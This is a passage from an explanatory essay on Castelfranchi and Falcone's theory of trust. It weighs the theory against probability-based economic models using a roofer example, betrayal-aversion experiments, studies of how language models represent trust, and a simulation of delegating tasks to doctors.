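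Beliefs in this system depend on everything that has happened so far, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check every formula in every such system, although they identify restricted versions that an algorithm can check. Their logic keeps competence and willingness apart while using probabilities throughout, so Castelfranchi and Falcone's analysis looks more like an improvement on the single number than an alternative to probability.

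### Language models and the components of trust

Programmers find beliefs and intentions difficult to encode by hand. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues therefore tested whether large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, could recognise the components of trust in a conversation (*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, 2025). They gave four models a description of trust drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, with willingness, competence and safety as its main factors. Safety, meaning the belief that the other person poses no threat, is not one of the seven beliefs.

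The models read five invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. After each one, they had to identify both people's goals, assess the trust between them and suggest how to improve it. In the fourth conversation, the student had missed a second deadline without asking for help. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the professor now doubted the student's competence but was still willing to support him. In a second exercise, the models played a supervisor or a student and planned ways to win the other's trust.

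The first author wrote reference answers, and the researchers scored the language models' answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched. GPT-4o did best overall. On the first conversation it scored 3 for everything except willingness, where it scored 2, but on the fourth it scored only 1 for safety. It also wrongly claimed that the professor had made a request about methodology. The study is a small pilot that uses one person's judgment as the standard. Because the prompt supplied the components, the study tested how well the models could apply the theory, not whether the theory is right.

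In a follow-up, *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of GPT-J-6B, a small and now old model, without giving it a theory of trust. For each concept they studied, they used 100 one-line stories that showed the concept and 100 that showed its opposite, all about two colleagues. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of stories and took the difference between the two averages as the model's representation of the concept. They then measured how closely each representation matched the one for trust, on a scale from −1 to 1.

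Willingness scored 0.89 and competence 0.85, but fulfilment scored only 0.43 and dependence 0.18. The ten concepts the researchers assigned to Castelfranchi's theory averaged 0.73, the highest of five theories, just ahead of Marsh's at 0.70. Eight of the ten passed the researchers' threshold of 0.6, also the most of any theory.

This ranking is weak evidence for the theory. A longer list of concepts has more chances to pass the threshold, and a rival theory did slightly better by proportion, with five of its six concepts above the threshold. The averages also depend heavily on a few words. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory averaged only 0.45, but would have averaged 0.72 without risk and benevolence. Benevolence scored −0.14, although its stories contrasted a colleague who kindly helps with one who deliberately causes harm. Debnath and colleagues conclude that the model does not associate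 benevolence with trust as that theory does, but this odd result may equally reflect a fault in the method.

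## Does the make-up of trust change the decision to rely on someone?

Castelfranchi and Falcone make two claims about the difference between internal and external trust. The first is that a person's decision to rely on someone may depend on whether she doubts the trustee or the circumstances, even if the overall probability of success is the same. The second is that these two kinds of doubt call for different remedies. They support both claims with examples but no data. The second claim is easier to establish because it needs only arithmetic.

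### Different remedies

Suppose the homeowner is considering two roofers, Hill and Price, and thinks each has a 0.54 chance of stopping the leak. She rates Hill's ability and willingness at 0.95 each, but his opportunity at 0.6, because he is free only in a week when rain is likely. She rates Price's willingness and opportunity at 0.95 each, but his ability at 0.6.

A temporary cover over the roof would raise Hill's opportunity to 0.9 and his total to 0.81. The cover would hardly raise Price's total, which would be only 0.57 even in perfect conditions. Training that raised Price's ability to 0.9 would bring his total to 0.81. Castelfranchi and Falcone give similar advice more generally. They suggest that someone who doubts the circumstances should look for guarantees, rules and protection against interference, while someone who doubts the trustee should work on the trustee's motivation, skill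 or confidence.

If a dry attic is worth £1,000 to her and a failed repair would cost her £2,000, Coleman's threshold is 0.67, so she should hire neither man without the cover. With the cover, hiring Hill has an expected value of about £440, so she should pay up to that much for it. If only Price is available, she should pay nothing for the cover, because she would still have to turn him down.

So a single number is not enough for choosing a remedy, and few economists would say it was. They would ask for the probability of success under each action open to her, including "hire Hill and rent a cover". Castelfranchi and Falcone's analysis helps her work out those probabilities.

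### The rest of the decision

The claim that people might decide differently when the overall probability is the same is more controversial, and the examples for it are weak. In one, a person completely trusts a man but thinks his task is impossible. In the other, the task is not difficult but she doesn't trust the man enough. An impossible task has no chance of success, so anyone should refuse to rely on the man, whatever she thinks of him. The two examples therefore don't have the same overall probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone also say only that people with different personalities or rules of thumb might decide differently, and they allow for a preference in either direction.

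In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, the decision to rely on someone depends on the degree of trust, the value of the goal, the person's general readiness to take risks, and a limit on acceptable damage. Suppose a roofer's blowtorch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of burning down a £300,000 house. The expected loss is £3, which would hardly affect Coleman's calculation. Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit allows the homeowner to refuse anyway, however unlikely the fire and however large the benefit. Taken literally, such a limit would rule out far too much, including taxi rides, since any of them could be fatal.

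The limit also doesn't make the source of the doubt matter in itself. It applies equally to Hill and Price if they could do equal damage. An unskilled roofer may put his foot through the ceiling, whereas one kept away by rain leaves the leak as it was. But then the possible losses differ, and Coleman's rule would also distinguish between the two men.

The formula for the degree of trust gives both men 0.54, so it can't distinguish between them either. It does show how much less internal trust the homeowner needs in a safe environment. At a threshold of 0.67, she needs internal trust of 0.89 if she puts opportunity at 0.75, but only 0.70 if she puts it at 0.95.

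The model is more helpful for distinguishing ways of trusting too much. A homeowner who hires a roofer because she wrongly puts his chance of success at 0.8 needs better evidence. If she knows that it is 0.5 but hires him when the stakes require 0.67, her estimate is right but she is taking too much risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone call both cases over-confidence. They do not apply the term to a third case, in which she keeps collecting references after she has good enough reason to hire him. She should stop when another reference is not worth the effort of getting it.

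Over-confident people check too little and leave too much to the trustee's discretion. Overly suspicious people miss good partners, waste time on checks and give such detailed instructions that the trustee can't use his own knowledge.

### Betting on a person or on chance

Several experiments bear on the claim that people facing the same odds may decide differently, although most compare relying on a person with relying on chance. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered volunteers at Harvard Business School a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. In one version, a stranger decided the result, receiving $15 if the volunteer got $15 and $22 if the volunteer got $8. In another, a lottery decided the result, and the payments to both people were the same as in the first version. In a third, a lottery decided the volunteer's payment and there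 was no stranger.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked how likely the $15 would have to be for the volunteer to take the gamble. Someone who cared only about her expected winnings should answer 2/7, or about 0.29, since she could lose $2 or gain $5. The average answer was 0.54 when a stranger decided, 0.32 when a lottery set both people's payments, and 0.37 when it set the volunteer's alone. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the gap between 0.54 and 0.32 to betrayal aversion, meaning that people expect to suffer a loss beyond the money if someone betrays their trust. Concern about the stranger's income can't easily explain the gap, because the possible payments were the same whether the stranger or the lottery decided.

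*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) added students from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. In all six countries, people demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery, by 0.15 on average. The gap ranged from 0.08 in Brazil to 0.25 in Oman. It was not statistically significant in Brazil or China, and was only weakly significant in Switzerland.

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found the reverse in 2009. In their game, a participant could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner. If the participant gave it away, the partner had $20 and could return $10 or keep it all. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer summarise two studies in *Trust versus Rationality*. In the first, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% on average, but wanted a 62% chance before they would gamble $5 to win $10. In the second, the figures were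 59% and 75%. Based on their own answers, only 30% of participants in each study should have trusted their partner, but 64% did in the first and 56% in the second.

People may be poor at stating such numbers, so Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told participants the odds. When participants had a 46% chance of getting back $10 for their $5, 54% trusted a partner, even though the expected return was only $4.60. Only 29% bet on an urn with the same odds and payoffs. When the chance was 80%, 70% trusted a partner and 78% bet on the urn.

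Fetchenhauer and Dunning concluded that the odds affect gambling much more than they affect trust. The rise in trust from 54% to 70% was not statistically significant, but with only 75 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two experiments, with 841 participants in all, that support their main finding. The perceived odds were on average the same in a trust game and a lottery, but participants took more risk in the trust game, and there was no sign of betrayal aversion.

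Fetchenhauer and Dunning think their findings conflict with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's because the two teams asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's volunteers set the terms on which they would trust someone, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants had to say yes or no to a particular partner, and a refusal might seem insulting. In another of their experiments, over 60% trusted a partner who had already been assigned to them, but only about 35% handed over the money when they had to do so before being assigned a partner. Dunning and colleagues also found that tension and guilt about refusing predicted people's choices better than their expectation of getting the money back did.

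People can choose differently even when two games have the same payoffs and both involve a human partner. Dunning and colleagues compared a trust game with one in which both players chose at the same time. In the first study, of 121 students, 63% took the risk in the trust game and 31% did in the simultaneous game. In the second, of 97 students, the figures were 56% and 36%. The students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, which explains part of the difference but not most of it. Many were puzzled to hear that the two games were largely equivalent.

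### Closer to internal and external doubt

Two experiments come closer to Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction, because they varied how much control the partner had over the result. In *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, Butler and Miller (2015) used Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs, in euros, with 158 students at Bocconi University in Milan. When the partner chose knowingly between the good and the bad outcome, students demanded an average probability of 0.54 for the good one. When he knew what was at stake but had to pick one of 17 cells without seeing its contents, they demanded 0.37. They demanded 0.50 when the partner picked a cell without knowing that he was in a game, and 0.47 when a random device determined the outcome.

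So the students accepted worse odds from a partner who would have liked to take their money but couldn't do so deliberately. *Social Risk* (Butler and Miller, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, described this as a preference for incompetent opponents over competent ones. Competence increases trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, where it means the ability to do what the trustor needs, but a selfish partner can use his competence against her.

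In the other experiment, Dunning and colleagues report that the share of participants who trusted their partner fell from 67% to 44% when he had to flip a coin to decide whether to return the money, although the participants' odds had slightly improved. Participants thought it less rude to keep their $5 when the partner's character was not in question. Removing the partner's choice thus made people less willing to take the risk, whereas it made them more willing in Butler and Miller's experiment. The difference fits Fetchenhauer and Dunning's explanation, since Butler and Miller's participants set their terms, while those in the coin experiment had to accept or refuse a partner.

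These results are good evidence that the choice depends on more than the odds and the money. But they don't test Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim directly, because every partner who was free to choose was able to return the money, and the only doubt was whether he would. A direct test would offer participants two helpers with the same success rate and payoffs, one who fails because of his own mistakes and one who fails because of bad conditions.

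In *When does competence matter*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) varied both competence and character in four experiments with a modified trust game. Competence reliably increased trust only when the partner's character was good. Castelfranchi and Falcone would predict a similar pattern, because they multiply ability, willingness and opportunity to get the degree of trust. If opportunity is certain, raising ability from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.27 to the degree of trust when willingness is 0.9, but only 0.06 when it is 0.2. The probability of success would change by the same amounts, however, so the finding doesn't favour Castelfranchi and Falcone's view over the economists'.

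### Problems with the minimum odds

The evidence for betrayal aversion depends on how Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured it. Volunteers named the minimum odds they would accept before learning what share of partners were trustworthy. If the share reached a volunteer's minimum, she took the gamble, and otherwise she received $10. Someone who maximises expected utility should name the same minimum whatever share she expects.

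Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, object that many people don't reason like this when probabilities are unknown. A volunteer may judge the whole arrangement at once instead of considering each possible share separately, and then her guess about the share can affect her minimum. Polipciuc and a colleague tested the method at Maastricht University in 2021 and report in *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* that people named lower minimum odds when their prospects were worse.

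This finding suggests another explanation for the gap. Bohnet and colleagues had considered that volunteers might expect mean experimenters to set poor odds in the lottery, but argued that this would not affect the volunteers' answers. If it did, volunteers would have named lower minimums for the lottery than for the trust game even without fearing betrayal. Butler and Miller used the same method, so their results are open to the same doubt.

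Li and colleagues measured attitudes differently. For each bet on an uncertain event, they found the known chance of winning a prize that a person considered equally good. They compared bets on nature, on other people's choices where no betrayal was possible, and on a partner's choice in a trust game. They found no betrayal aversion, but people were less sensitive to differences in likelihood when they bet on a partner's trustworthiness. People preferred to bet on nature when a good outcome was likely and on a partner when it was unlikely. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's 2011 figures show a similar pattern, although their participants knew the odds. Trusting was much more common than gambling when the chance of a good outcome was 46%, and slightly less common when it was 80%.

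### Betrayal as a cost

An economist can accept that betrayal hurts and include it in the utilities, as Bohnet and colleagues do. They give the good outcome a utility of 1, the bad outcome 0 and the certain payment s. If the bad outcome results from betrayal, its utility is −b. The minimum acceptable probability m of a trustworthy partner then satisfies

m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−b) = s

so m = (s + b)/(1 + b). In the lottery there is no betrayal, so the minimum is simply s. With the American averages of 0.32 for s and 0.54 for m, b is about 0.48. Betrayal would thus cost the volunteer almost half the difference in value between $15 and $8, on top of the money.

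This reply can produce the result that Castelfranchi and Falcone claim. Suppose Hill could fail only because of the weather, and another roofer, Reed, could fail only by abandoning the job for a better-paid one. Each has a 0.54 chance of success. On the same scale, hiring Hill is worth 0.54, while hiring Reed is worth 0.54 − 0.46 × 0.48, or about 0.32. If the homeowner's best alternative is worth 0.4, she should hire Hill but not Reed.

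She is still maximising expected utility, but she can no longer calculate it from the overall probability alone. She needs to know how likely each man is to fail through bad luck and how likely he is to fail through disloyalty. Whether she faces "the same stakes" with both men depends on whether the pain of betrayal counts as part of the stakes.

One weakness of the reply is that an economist could add a new dislike after every surprising result. Explaining Bohnet and Zeckhauser's findings takes a dislike of being betrayed, and explaining Fetchenhauer and Dunning's takes a dislike of refusing to trust. These dislikes explain something only if an estimate of their strength from one experiment predicts choices in another. Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim does no better, since it doesn't predict which kind of doubt people will find worse.

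### Choosing a doctor

In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues used a simulation to test whether programs choose better helpers when they reason about abilities, dispositions and circumstances. The title uses Bacharach and Gambetta's terms for visible signs (manifesta) and hidden qualities (krypta). The programs had to delegate each medical task to one of 100 simulated doctors. Each doctor belonged to a professional category, such as dentist or surgeon, and a dispositional one, such as careful or distracted. These categories set the range of the doctor's skills and attitudes. The skills and attitudes determined how well the doctor did the task, though external conditions could also raise or lower the result.

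Falcone and colleagues compared six strategies over 200 rounds. A score of 1 meant choosing the best doctor available every time. These are the average scores for a dental operation:

| Basis for choosing a doctor | No external influence | Influence up to 5% | Influence up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Past results | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
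| Categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Categories and external conditions | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Without external influence, the program that used categories and past results found the best doctor within about 25 rounds. The program that used past results alone took 100 rounds because it tried every doctor once, but it then did equally well. More information did not always help. When the external influence was small, the program with all three kinds of information did worse than the one that ignored external conditions, apparently because it gave them too much weight.

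The set-up strongly favoured programs that used categories. The visible signs of a doctor's profession and disposition were always accurate, and the programs that considered external conditions had exact information about them. The program that relied on past results had no information about professions, and Falcone and colleagues themselves call its statistical model naive. A better statistical program would surely have tried the dentists first for a dental operation. When the task was to treat an infection, which required no particular specialty, the lead over the program that relied on past results shrank to 0.92 against 0.84.

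The simulation shows that information about abilities and circumstances is useful, which Coleman would not have denied. But it has little bearing on whether the make-up of trust matters when the total is fixed, because the category-based programs combined their information into a single trust value and chose the doctor with the highest value.
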